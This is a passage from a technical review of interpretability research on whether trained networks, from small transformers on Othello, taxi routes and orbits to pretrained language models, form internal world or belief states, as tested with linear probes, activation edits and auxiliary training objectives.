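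The formula suggests computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes seemed to find these steps in order. At the position of the digit $D$, they read $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 in the first layer and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96 two layers later. The answer was most readable at the output positions near the end, where $R^2$ was 0.94. A linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ themselves reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient.

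Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the $D$ position. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the $D$ position with those from a second prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output used the quotient stored there, changing any of the inputs should have affected the answer. When the second prompt differed in $N$ or in $B$, the answer stayed the same in 100% of cases. When it differed in $D$, the answer changed to the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases.

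This test is unusually complete. The $D$ position comes last in the prompt, so anything computed there can reach the answer only through the keys and values that the output positions read. Darade and Thorat replaced these keys and values at every layer, so the edit covered every path from $D$ to the answer. Information can still reach the answer without passing through $D$, because the output positions also attend directly to $N$ and $B$.

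The timing supports the same conclusion. Blocking the output's attention to the $D$ position from the third layer onward left accuracy at 91%, even though the quotient was easy to read in those layers. Blocking it from the second layer onward reduced accuracy to 35%. A search for the most important connections found mostly separate routes carrying $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output. About a fifth of the possible connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy.

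The network may compute a quotient at the $D$ position, where nothing uses it, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Darade and Thorat suggest that weights which help the output positions combine the three inputs may produce related quantities at $D$, which can also attend to $N$ and $B$. Training puts little pressure on the network to remove such by-products if they do no harm. The result is also partly explained by the network's structure before training, since probes could already read much of the quotient from untrained networks. At the $D$ position, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

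The network may still compute the quotient at the output positions, which receive all three inputs. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how those positions produce the answer, but they showed that it doesn't come from the quotient that a probe reads at the $D$ position.

### A state that every path must use

Belay (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Towards Computational Provenance* by building networks split in two at a known point. The input is four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each from 0 to 15. The first part computes a state $z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16$. The second part receives only $z_2$ and $d$, and computes $z_3 = (5z_2+d) \bmod 16$. The answer is $y = z_3 \bmod 8$, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ can affect it only through $z_2$.

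For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, the state $z_2$ is 4, $z_3$ is 5 and the answer is 5. Replacing $z_2$ with 12 changes $z_3$ to 13, but the answer is still 5, even though the network depends entirely on $z_2$, because 4 and 12 lead to the same answer. Other replacements changed the answer exactly as expected from the arithmetic. An edit that doesn't change the output is therefore evidence that the state isn't used only if the new state should give a different output.

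Belay also trained ordinary transformers on the answers alone. They reached 100% accuracy, but in the one network that he probed, linear probes at 20 combinations of layer and position identified $z_2$ at most 23.8% of the time. Guessing would give about 6%. He warns that this doesn't show the information is absent. Part of it is certainly available to a stronger reader, since anyone who knows the answer and $d$ can calculate

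$$z_2 \bmod 8 = 5(y-d) \bmod 8.$$

The network may also not need to compute $z_2$ as a separate step, since it could combine all four inputs at once and get the same answers.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to edit

In larger pretrained models, the layer where a fact is easiest to read is often not the layer where editing it has the most effect. In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. We would expect this if later layers keep information that earlier ones have already used.

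*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports two mismatches between probe accuracy and the effect of editing activations in models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe using the full activation was almost perfect at every layer, but editing along a single vision–language direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, a probe succeeded only at certain layers, and editing a single direction had no effect.

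A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into features found by a sparse autoencoder. When features were chosen partly for how they activate, deleting them changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases. That is nearly three times the rate for the features best aligned with the probe's weights. A feature that closely matches the probe's direction can still contribute little if it is rarely active.

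In chess models, Balogh and Jelasity found only a limited causal connection between linear board probes and the predicted moves, so even board games don't always show the clear agreement found in the Othello experiments.

But a state can also appear unused because the edit was too weak. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, deleting the probe's direction reduced the accuracy measure by 0.02%, but deleting every linearly readable direction removed almost all of the model's ability. The arithmetic study gives the best evidence here that a readable quantity is unused, because its edits replaced all the information that could leave the position.

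### Taxi routes that lead to the same corner

Probe results can also conflict with a model's behaviour. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One transformer was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

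One test compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. It sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also gave every turn in them at least a 1% probability after the other. A pair failed if any turn fell below that threshold. A second test checked whether the networks recognised continuations that are legal from one place but not from another.

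| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Equivalent routes get the same continuations | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The failures appear only over several turns. With continuations of one turn, the random-walk network scored 100% on the test of equivalent routes. The failures also had practical consequences. When the researchers forced the shortest-route network to take the legal turn it gave the lowest probability 1% of the time, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. When they did so 10% of the time, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk network did much better, but its share still fell to 51% when three quarters of its turns were forced.

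Vafa and colleagues also drew the street maps implied by the routes each network generated. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over nearby streets. Random mistakes don't seem to explain this, because a correct map with errors added at the same rate looked far more like Manhattan.

The same contrast appears in Othello. Two networks did similarly well on legal moves and board probes, but the one trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating equivalent move sequences alike, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

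A probe succeeds if the location can be extracted from the activations, whatever else they contain. A model passes the test of equivalent routes only if everything else about the route has almost no effect on its later predictions. A perfect location probe can't guarantee this, because different prompts almost always leave different activations in a transformer, and those differences could affect the predictions. A model that fails the test may still encode the location.

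### A good map and a weak position signal

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk taxi network to find out which part fails. They found a separate direction for each intersection, and at layer 18 these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the network so that the taxi's encoded position was next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then reached the destination in at least one case. That standard is lenient, but the result shows that the network can use the encoded position.

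To test the map, researchers inserted an intersection's direction into the network, gave the network a turn and checked which intersection's signal grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. The network also represents the direction of the destination. Removing that information left the network's turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

The network's weakness is that its directions overlap. It has 4,516 of them, and 90% of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others. This is harmless while the true position has a strong signal, but on long journeys that are still far from their destination, the signal weakens and the noise grows. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of one test.

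In that test, a probe could still identify the taxi's location 99% of the time, but 8.5% of journeys included an illegal turn. In about a quarter of these errors, the correct intersection had the strongest signal. A probe that reports the strongest signal would be right, but the later layers also respond to weaker signals for other intersections and favor turns that are legal there. Removing the weaker signals eliminated 90% of the probability given to illegal turns in these cases.

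Beckmann and colleagues also repeated the test of equivalent routes on 146 pairs. Both routes decoded to the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the location stayed readable in 99.8% of cases. The network usually represented the taxi's location correctly at the end of both routes, and the errors arose later.

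This is a good answer to the claim that the network has no coherent map, but it doesn't refute the behavioural results. The network still makes illegal turns in situations that a correct map would handle. The main analysis also covers only the random-walk network, so it doesn't show whether the much worse networks trained on shortest routes have a good map too.

The network estimates the current location from the intersection signals at several earlier tokens. Erasing those signals makes the estimate worse, but erasing the earlier turns does not. So even when a probe can read the location from the activation at the latest token, that activation is only part of the intermediate state that the rest of the computation uses.

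Changing the training objective can improve the behaviour. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. It reports a score of 0.71 for equivalent routes, the best of the four objectives it compares. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports improvements from predicting several turns at once.

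### Orbits without gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

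The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they used a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

They also gave Othello boards random labels of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and measured how often the networks gave matching answers for games that reach the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Further experiments suggested that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When trained to output the whole board, they often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the correct one. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping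 in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

These results are compatible with the almost perfect Othello probes. A probe is trained on many labelled examples, so it can find the few directions that encode each square. A network learning a new task from little data may rely on whatever varies most in its activations, which could be the legal moves or the order of play. The test shows that the network doesn't use the board by default when it learns something new, but it could still use the board to predict moves.

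Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial vector, so the vectors did not initially encode which bins were close together. After training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues see this as fatal, because gravity depends on distance. That seems too strong, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly and may store distances in a form that a linear probe can't read.

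New networks were then trained on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates with noise added to the inputs. When a network could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse from it with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When a network could use only the last two, the scores were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The first network seems to continue a curve, as Kepler's laws would allow, while the second seems to use something like Newton's laws. The network with the longer history made better predictions.

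The result for two positions is less remarkable than it sounds. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, which here equals the force per unit of mass. The first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the force is most of what remains for the network's nonlinear layers to compute. Any network that predicts well from two positions is likely to make it readable. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and didn't edit the force or train their networks on new tasks, so they haven't shown that these networks would pass the test that the original one failed.

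## What training must demand before the state appears

Training changes a network's weights only to reduce its loss, so it pushes the network to store a fact about the world only if that fact helps reduce the loss. A perfect predictor is a useful starting point because we can prove mathematically what information it would have to keep.

### What a perfect predictor has to keep

A sufficient state is a summary $b_t$ of the past that predicts the future as well as the entire past does:

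$$P(\text{future}\mid b_t) = P(\text{future}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The full record of the past is always sufficient, so smaller summaries are more interesting. The smallest groups together pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) calls these groups causal states. In Othello games made of random legal moves, the board and the player to move are a sufficient state, because the order in which the discs were placed doesn't affect what can happen next.

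The past often doesn't reveal exactly what state the world is in. A sufficient state can then be a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example. A machine outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the machine is. If $\eta$ is the observer's current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after digit $x$ is

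$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ outputs $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the first digit is 1. The machine was either at its fixed 1, which always gives a 1, or at its random digit, which gives a 1 half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The next digit is therefore random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. Other beginnings give the following beliefs.

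| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after it is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A recurrent network that kept only the even odds would lose the information it needs to predict that later digit. A transformer could still recover the information by attending to the earlier digits. Perfect next-token prediction therefore requires a recurrent network to keep the distinction between 10 and 01 in its state, while a transformer only needs the distinction to remain available to later positions.

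The belief is a fairer target for a probe than the machine's true state, because the tokens so far determine the belief completely. In the example, no reader can name the true state more than two thirds of the time after a single 1. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) likewise notes that transformers trained on such processes generally can't infer the true hidden state from the tokens so far.

### The geometry of beliefs in a transformer

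A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to one. The machine above produces only a few such points, but a process called Mess3 produces a fractal. Mess3 has three hidden states, each of which tends to persist and makes one of three tokens more likely.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, then fitted a linear regression from the transformer's final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs. The regression found a plane in which the activations formed the same fractal. The match improved during training, and it held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

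Mess3 is a weak test of whether a network represents more than its next-token probabilities. The probabilities of the three tokens are an invertible linear function of the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would also show the fractal.

Their other process avoids this problem. It outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, but succeeded on the activations of all the layers joined together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

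This fits the account of what training demands. Just before the output, the network can merge beliefs that give the same prediction. Later positions can use attention to read an earlier position at every layer, so the distinctions between those beliefs may be spread across all the layers at that position. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier to get. The extra inputs can't be the full explanation, though, because the fit improved as the network's loss fell.

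Optimal prediction doesn't require the beliefs to be linearly readable, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The evidence that trained networks do represent them linearly comes from experiments.

### Later tests of the same idea

The 2024 study didn't edit any activations. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited activations in the original Mess3 network and found that the readers that decoded best were the worst for editing.

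| How they chose the directions | Decoding error | Output error after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the edits themselves | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ridge regression penalises large weights. For a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target, the weight from $n$ examples is

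$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and ordinary regression has $\lambda = 0$. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10 from ordinary regression, while one with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets only 0.5. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.5. Ordinary regression can thus put nearly all its weight on directions that barely vary and that the network doesn't use.

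The successful edits show that the output depends on a plane encoding the belief, but not that the network uses this plane to update beliefs. This is because Emneby and colleagues edited the activations just before the output, and in Mess3 changing the belief is equivalent to changing the next-token prediction.

Earlier in the network, the state can have a different form. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined a one-layer transformer between its attention and its feed-forward part. They found a fractal there too, but not the one that correct beliefs form. Attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, so the best it can easily do is

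$$P(S_t) + \sum_{s\le t}\big[P(S_t\mid x_s) - P(S_t)\big],$$

where $S_t$ is the hidden state and $x_s$ is the token at position $s$. Suppose the hidden state never changes and a token A comes from state A 60% of the time and from each of the other two states 20% of the time. One A raises the probability of state A from 1/3 to 0.6. After three As, correct updating gives 0.93, but the sum gives 1.13, which isn't a probability at all. The feed-forward part then turns this approximation into something close to the correct belief. A probe for exact beliefs applied just after attention would be looking for something the network hadn't finished computing.

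Some networks may work without belief updating. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could reliably learn one three-state process, and found that a single layer with one attention head was enough. It attended mostly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. When old tokens carry little information about the future, a window of recent ones is nearly a sufficient state, so training puts little pressure on the network to build anything else.

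The form of the state also seems to depend on what networks learn easily. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and gave every combination of their outputs its own token. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five processes. A joint belief about all five varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but a separate belief about each needs only $5 \times 2 = 10$ in total. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but a larger one with 480 gave similar results.

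Even when the parts depended on one another, so that keeping a separate belief about each lost some information, the networks started with separate beliefs and added dimensions only gradually. What a network needs to minimize the loss therefore doesn't fully determine what it represents partway through training. If this carries over to richer data, a probe for one part of the world may work well even when nobody can write down the complete belief.

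### Reachability, admission and assignment

A perfect predictor keeps every distinction that could ever matter, however slightly. Real training stops short of perfection, and networks that simulate an environment usually learn from several signals at once. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates the possible reasons why a fact is or isn't found in such a network:

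- **Reachability:** do the training inputs and targets contain enough information to identify the fact?
- **Admission:** can a simple probe recover the fact from the trained network's activations?
- **Assignment:** if the network could have obtained the fact from several sources, which source did it use?

A network that simulates a robot's surroundings can learn to store an object's colour by learning to reconstruct the frames, because the colour is visible in every frame. If an instruction appears only once, the network has to keep it in its recurrent state. Friction is never visible, but the network can infer it from how things move. The network can learn a fact that doesn't affect the observations only if a training target depends on it.

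Vakalis tested admission in a model built like DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns to simulate its environment. The model's internal state has a recurrent part $h$ and a part $z$ that it samples at each step. The world consisted of four slowly changing numbers. A fixed function combined them with a much more variable distractor to produce images. A linear reader could recover the four numbers from the images with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so they were reachable. But when the model learned to reconstruct the images, $z$ encoded mainly the distractor.

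When an added output was trained to predict the four numbers and could read both parts of the state, $h$ and $z$, it took the numbers from $h$, and $z$ didn't change. When the output could read only $z$, the numbers appeared there. A training target therefore requires the information to reach the output, but not by any particular path unless the architecture blocks the others.

Reinforcement learning often supplies a single target, the expected reward. When Vakalis trained the model to predict one fixed weighted sum of the four numbers, a probe recovered the four numbers with an $R^2$ of only 0.10 and the weighted sum with an $R^2$ of 0.49. When the model was trained to predict all four numbers, the $R^2$ for recovering them was 0.765.

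Those two runs also differed in the design of the output, so a further experiment changed only the number of independent targets. One, two, three and four targets led to one, two, three and four recoverable directions. Giving a single target more weight in the loss didn't add a second direction, and shuffling the targets among examples removed the effect. If $L$ is the vector of the four numbers, $\Sigma_L$ its covariance and $Y = U^\top L$ the targets, the number that matters is

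$$r = \mathrm{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U).$$

If two of the four numbers are $x$ and $y$, the targets $x+2y$ and $x-y$ count as two, but $x+2y$ and $2x+4y$ count as one, because the second is double the first. The same pattern held when the targets passed through the model's own reward-predicting output, though only on average across three runs.

The rule applies only to facts that the other signals leave out. In another environment, where each observation showed all four numbers plainly, a model trained only to reconstruct observations stored all four, so it didn't need a reward target to learn them.

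This may help explain why Othello-GPT represents the entire board. Its training target is a probability for each of 60 squares, and whether a move to each square is legal depends on a different set of discs, so a single loss imposes many independent requirements. But Vakalis established the exact count only for targets that are weighted sums, and legal moves are far from weighted sums.

### A fact worth 0.3% of the loss

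In a different environment, Vakalis found that training never led the network to represent a quantity that could be estimated from its observations. In one observation channel, each value depended partly on the previous one, and the strength of that dependence, $\theta_4$, stayed fixed throughout an episode. $\theta_4$ can't be determined from a single frame, but products of neighbouring frames predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.81.

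Five models trained only on next-token prediction failed to store $\theta_4$. Linear and nonlinear probes at every tested part of the state did no better than probes on shuffled data. An ideal predictor that inferred $\theta_4$ from the past would gain only 0.041 to 0.045 nats, or 0.32% to 0.35% of the total loss, over one that used just the current frame.

Vakalis then added an output to predict $\theta_4$, keeping the same architecture, data and number of training steps. In one run, a probe recovered $\theta_4$ with an $R^2$ of 0.78. In a second run, the network memorised the training episodes instead. It learned to infer $\theta_4$ in new episodes only when the extra target had ten times the weight.

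This shows that the model could store the fact but ordinary training didn't make it do so, probably because storing it improved prediction so little. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, which would require making $\theta_4$ more useful for prediction while changing nothing else. Vakalis describes the result as exploratory. It is still a reason for caution about the argument from perfect prediction, since an ideal predictor's belief would have included $\theta_4$.

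### When the network has two sources

A network might take a fact from whichever source reduces its loss more. Vakalis tested this with a parameter that the model could read directly from each frame or infer from how the system responded over time. Vakalis measured how much the loss would rise without each source, then chose one setting in which the frames mattered more and one in which the response over time did. Before training, Vakalis predicted that the model would switch sources between the two settings.

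The model used the frames in both settings, even though it could learn the parameter from the response over time, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, when the frames no longer showed it. The experiment doesn't explain why the model used the frames. They may have been easier to learn from early in training, leaving little pressure to learn the harder method.

What a network stores can also depend on chance. At a setting where the model was only just beginning to learn from the response over time, Vakalis trained 20 copies that differed only in their random starts. The parameter was readable in nine of them. A probing result from one trained network, as in much of the Othello work, may therefore be weak evidence about another network trained in the same way, at least for facts near this boundary.

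### Training a network to have a readable state

If ordinary training doesn't demand a state, a researcher can add the demand. The most direct method is to make a probe part of training. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained LSTMs on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The network received only distances to nearby obstacles, compressed into eight numbers, and predicted the next eight. The total loss was

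$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}},$$

where the second term is the error of linear probes for facts such as the bird's height, speed and angle.

The extra task improved prediction by about as much as doubling the network's size, even though we might expect the two to compete, and prediction was still improving at $\lambda = 64$. It also made facts that weren't among the probe's targets easier to read than in an untrained network, which ordinary training did not do. Training became more stable too, although many runs still failed. Among networks with 256 units, 62.5% of those trained with the probe finished without diverging, compared with 10% of those trained without it.

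The benefit doesn't seem general. When Balogh and Jelasity trained a chess model to report the board as well as predict moves, it was just as easy to force into illegal moves. The Flappy Bird network had to infer hidden quantities such as speed from limited observations, so labels may have helped it more. The method also needs labels, which are easy to get from a game but not from ordinary text.

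Two other methods need no labels, because they train the network to form a state sufficient for prediction rather than to represent particular facts. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) trains one encoder to read the beginning of a sequence and another to read its end. The model uses both encodings to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end.

They proved that if these predictions are perfect, the encoding of the beginning is a belief state. With an empty ending, the model can use that encoding to sample the sequence's last token. It then treats that token as the ending, samples the one before it, and works backwards until it has the whole future. The model gets all its information about the past from that one encoding, so the encoding must contain everything the past reveals about the future.

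Hu and colleagues also proved that ordinary next-token prediction gives no such guarantee for the vector just before the output. Predicting each of several future tokens separately doesn't give one either. Suppose that after one history the next two bits are random but always equal, and after another they are random and independent. In both cases, each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model could give the two histories the same vector and still predict each bit's probabilities perfectly.

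*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, whose taxi results appeared earlier, uses one transformer and a small extra network. The extra network has to predict the transformer's final vector at the next position from its final vector at the current position and the next token. The paper proves that meeting this requirement and predicting the next token correctly also produces a belief state. The machine with the repeating digits shows why. If 10 and 01 led to the same vector, the extra network would have to predict the same next vector for both after another 0. But the transformer must predict a 1 from the vector after 100 and a 0 from the vector after 010.

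Taken literally, the definition of a belief state is weaker than it seems. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never leave an ordinary transformer in the same final state, so an arbitrarily powerful decoder could nearly always recover the prompt from that state and use it to predict the future. The new objectives are useful because they require small networks to do the decoding.

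Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on graphs with several paths leading out from one node, where the model has to write the path to a given goal. Models trained the ordinary way chose the first step at random, while the Belief State Transformer solved every graph they tried. When they removed either the second encoder or the backward prediction, it guessed too. The later paper's tests used a fixed set of 200,000 examples. There, the Belief State Transformer began to fail on graphs with seven paths, but models trained with next-latent prediction still solved nearly all of them.

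On the Manhattan taxi routes, next-latent prediction reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final vectors from 160.1 to 52.7 and raised the share of journeys that were valid despite frequent forced detours from 85% to 95%. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had nearly as few effective dimensions (57.7) and did equally well on detours. But it was no better than ordinary training at treating equivalent routes alike, so a compact state doesn't necessarily ignore irrelevant history.

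The gains on ordinary text are small so far. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.82% to 59.21% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

### Does an installed state count as emergent?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model emergent if no simple function of the output reveals it. By that standard, the bird's height isn't emergent in Zahorodnii's networks when the probe is one of their outputs, and neither are the numbers Vakalis used as targets. The facts that became readable without being targets could be emergent, and so could a map of Manhattan in a network trained by next-latent prediction, since streets aren't part of that objective.

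The standard also applies to ordinary training. The beliefs in the Mess3 network aren't emergent, because they are a linear function of the token probabilities, but the beliefs in the three-bit network can be emergent.

If a researcher removes the probe after training, the bird's height is no longer an output, so it may count as emergent under this definition even though training explicitly required it. It seems more informative to report what the loss required. A state that someone trained into the network is little evidence of what prediction alone would have produced, but it can be just as useful to the network.

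### A world model recovered from choices

Richens and colleagues proved that training must also produce knowledge of the world if the resulting agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps.

An agent's choices can reveal this knowledge. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. A researcher offers an agent two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most $k$" from 7 onwards, so the researcher can infer from the switching point that the probability is about 0.7.

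Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the estimates shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals of $n$ steps, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose actions at random, and proved a version that requires competence at a smaller range of goals.

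The method works even on agents whose weights are private, but it can't show where in the network the knowledge lies. Each choice comes from a separate run with a different goal, and the researcher works out the door's probability, 0.7, by comparing the choices. No activation in any of those runs has to represent that probability. An agent that had stored the right first action for every goal would make the same choices, and a probe for the door's probability might find nothing.

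## World state in pretrained language models

A program can compute the correct board for any list of Othello moves and check a probe's output against that board. No such program exists for ordinary text, so researchers who study models trained on text have to choose a few facts they can label. Some are facts about the situation in the prompt, such as where Ana put the key, which a model must infer from the text. Others are general knowledge, such as the latitude of Nairobi, which a model can only have learned in training. In both cases, the wording of the prompt often reveals part of the answer.

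### Situations described in a text

Li, Nye and Andreas, who read the contents of a chest from T5's activations, also edited a situation the model had encoded. In a task about beakers of coloured liquid, they encoded one text in which someone empties the first beaker and another in which someone empties the second. They kept the encoding of the first text but replaced the vectors for the words describing the second beaker with those from the other text. No one empties both beakers in either text, yet the instructions the model then wrote tended to fit a situation in which both were empty. The decoder receives the source text only through the encoder's outputs, and the edit changed just a few of them, so this is good evidence that the decoder uses the state encoded in those outputs.

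Those models had extra training on the task. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied a general model, Llama-3.2-3B, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. The researchers also checked whether the average activation for a combined relation, such as "above and to the left", points the same way as the sum of the averages for "above" and "left". Across such combinations, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.40 in the full activation space and 0.99 after they projected the activations onto the few directions in which the relations varied most.

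A language model could produce these results without much of a world model. The sentence states the relation, so a probe only needs to detect a word, and vectors reduced to a few dimensions can differ in only a few ways. A harder test would be to decode a relation that the text implies but doesn't state, such as where a book is relative to a table when the text places each of them relative to a cup.

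Small changes to a conversation better test whether a model keeps track of things. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) altered a word or two in conversations about where people had left objects. In one, a speaker is asked whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the answer changes from "he didn't" to "he did". A model gets credit for "robust accuracy" only if it answers a yes–no question correctly for the original conversation and every altered version.

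In the hand-written part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the original questions and 72% of the altered ones correctly, but its robust accuracy was 49%, and none of the ten models did better. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four versions right only 32% of the time. A bias towards one answer explains many of the errors in smaller models. For example, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 17% of those whose answer was "yes". The ten models were small or old (the best known was GPT-3.5), so these results are weak evidence about the largest current models. We also can't tell from a wrong answer whether a model failed to update its record of the oranges or updated it but didn't use it.

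A model that is writing a story might also represent what is about to happen. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 stories with four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Linear probes on the writing model's activations at the end of each event predicted the labels of later events.

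For the next event, the probes' average precision, which measures how well they rank events that have a label above events that don't, was between 0.64 and 0.75. Predictions based only on how common each label is scored 0.19 to 0.28 lower. The probes kept some of this advantage for at least four events ahead. But when Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on embeddings of the story so far, the probes scored only 0.04 to 0.09 higher for the next event, and not reliably higher for any later one. This is a demanding baseline because the embeddings came from a separate neural network, which may itself represent much of the plot. Still, it shows that most of the probes' apparent ability to predict later events doesn't require access to the writing model's activations.

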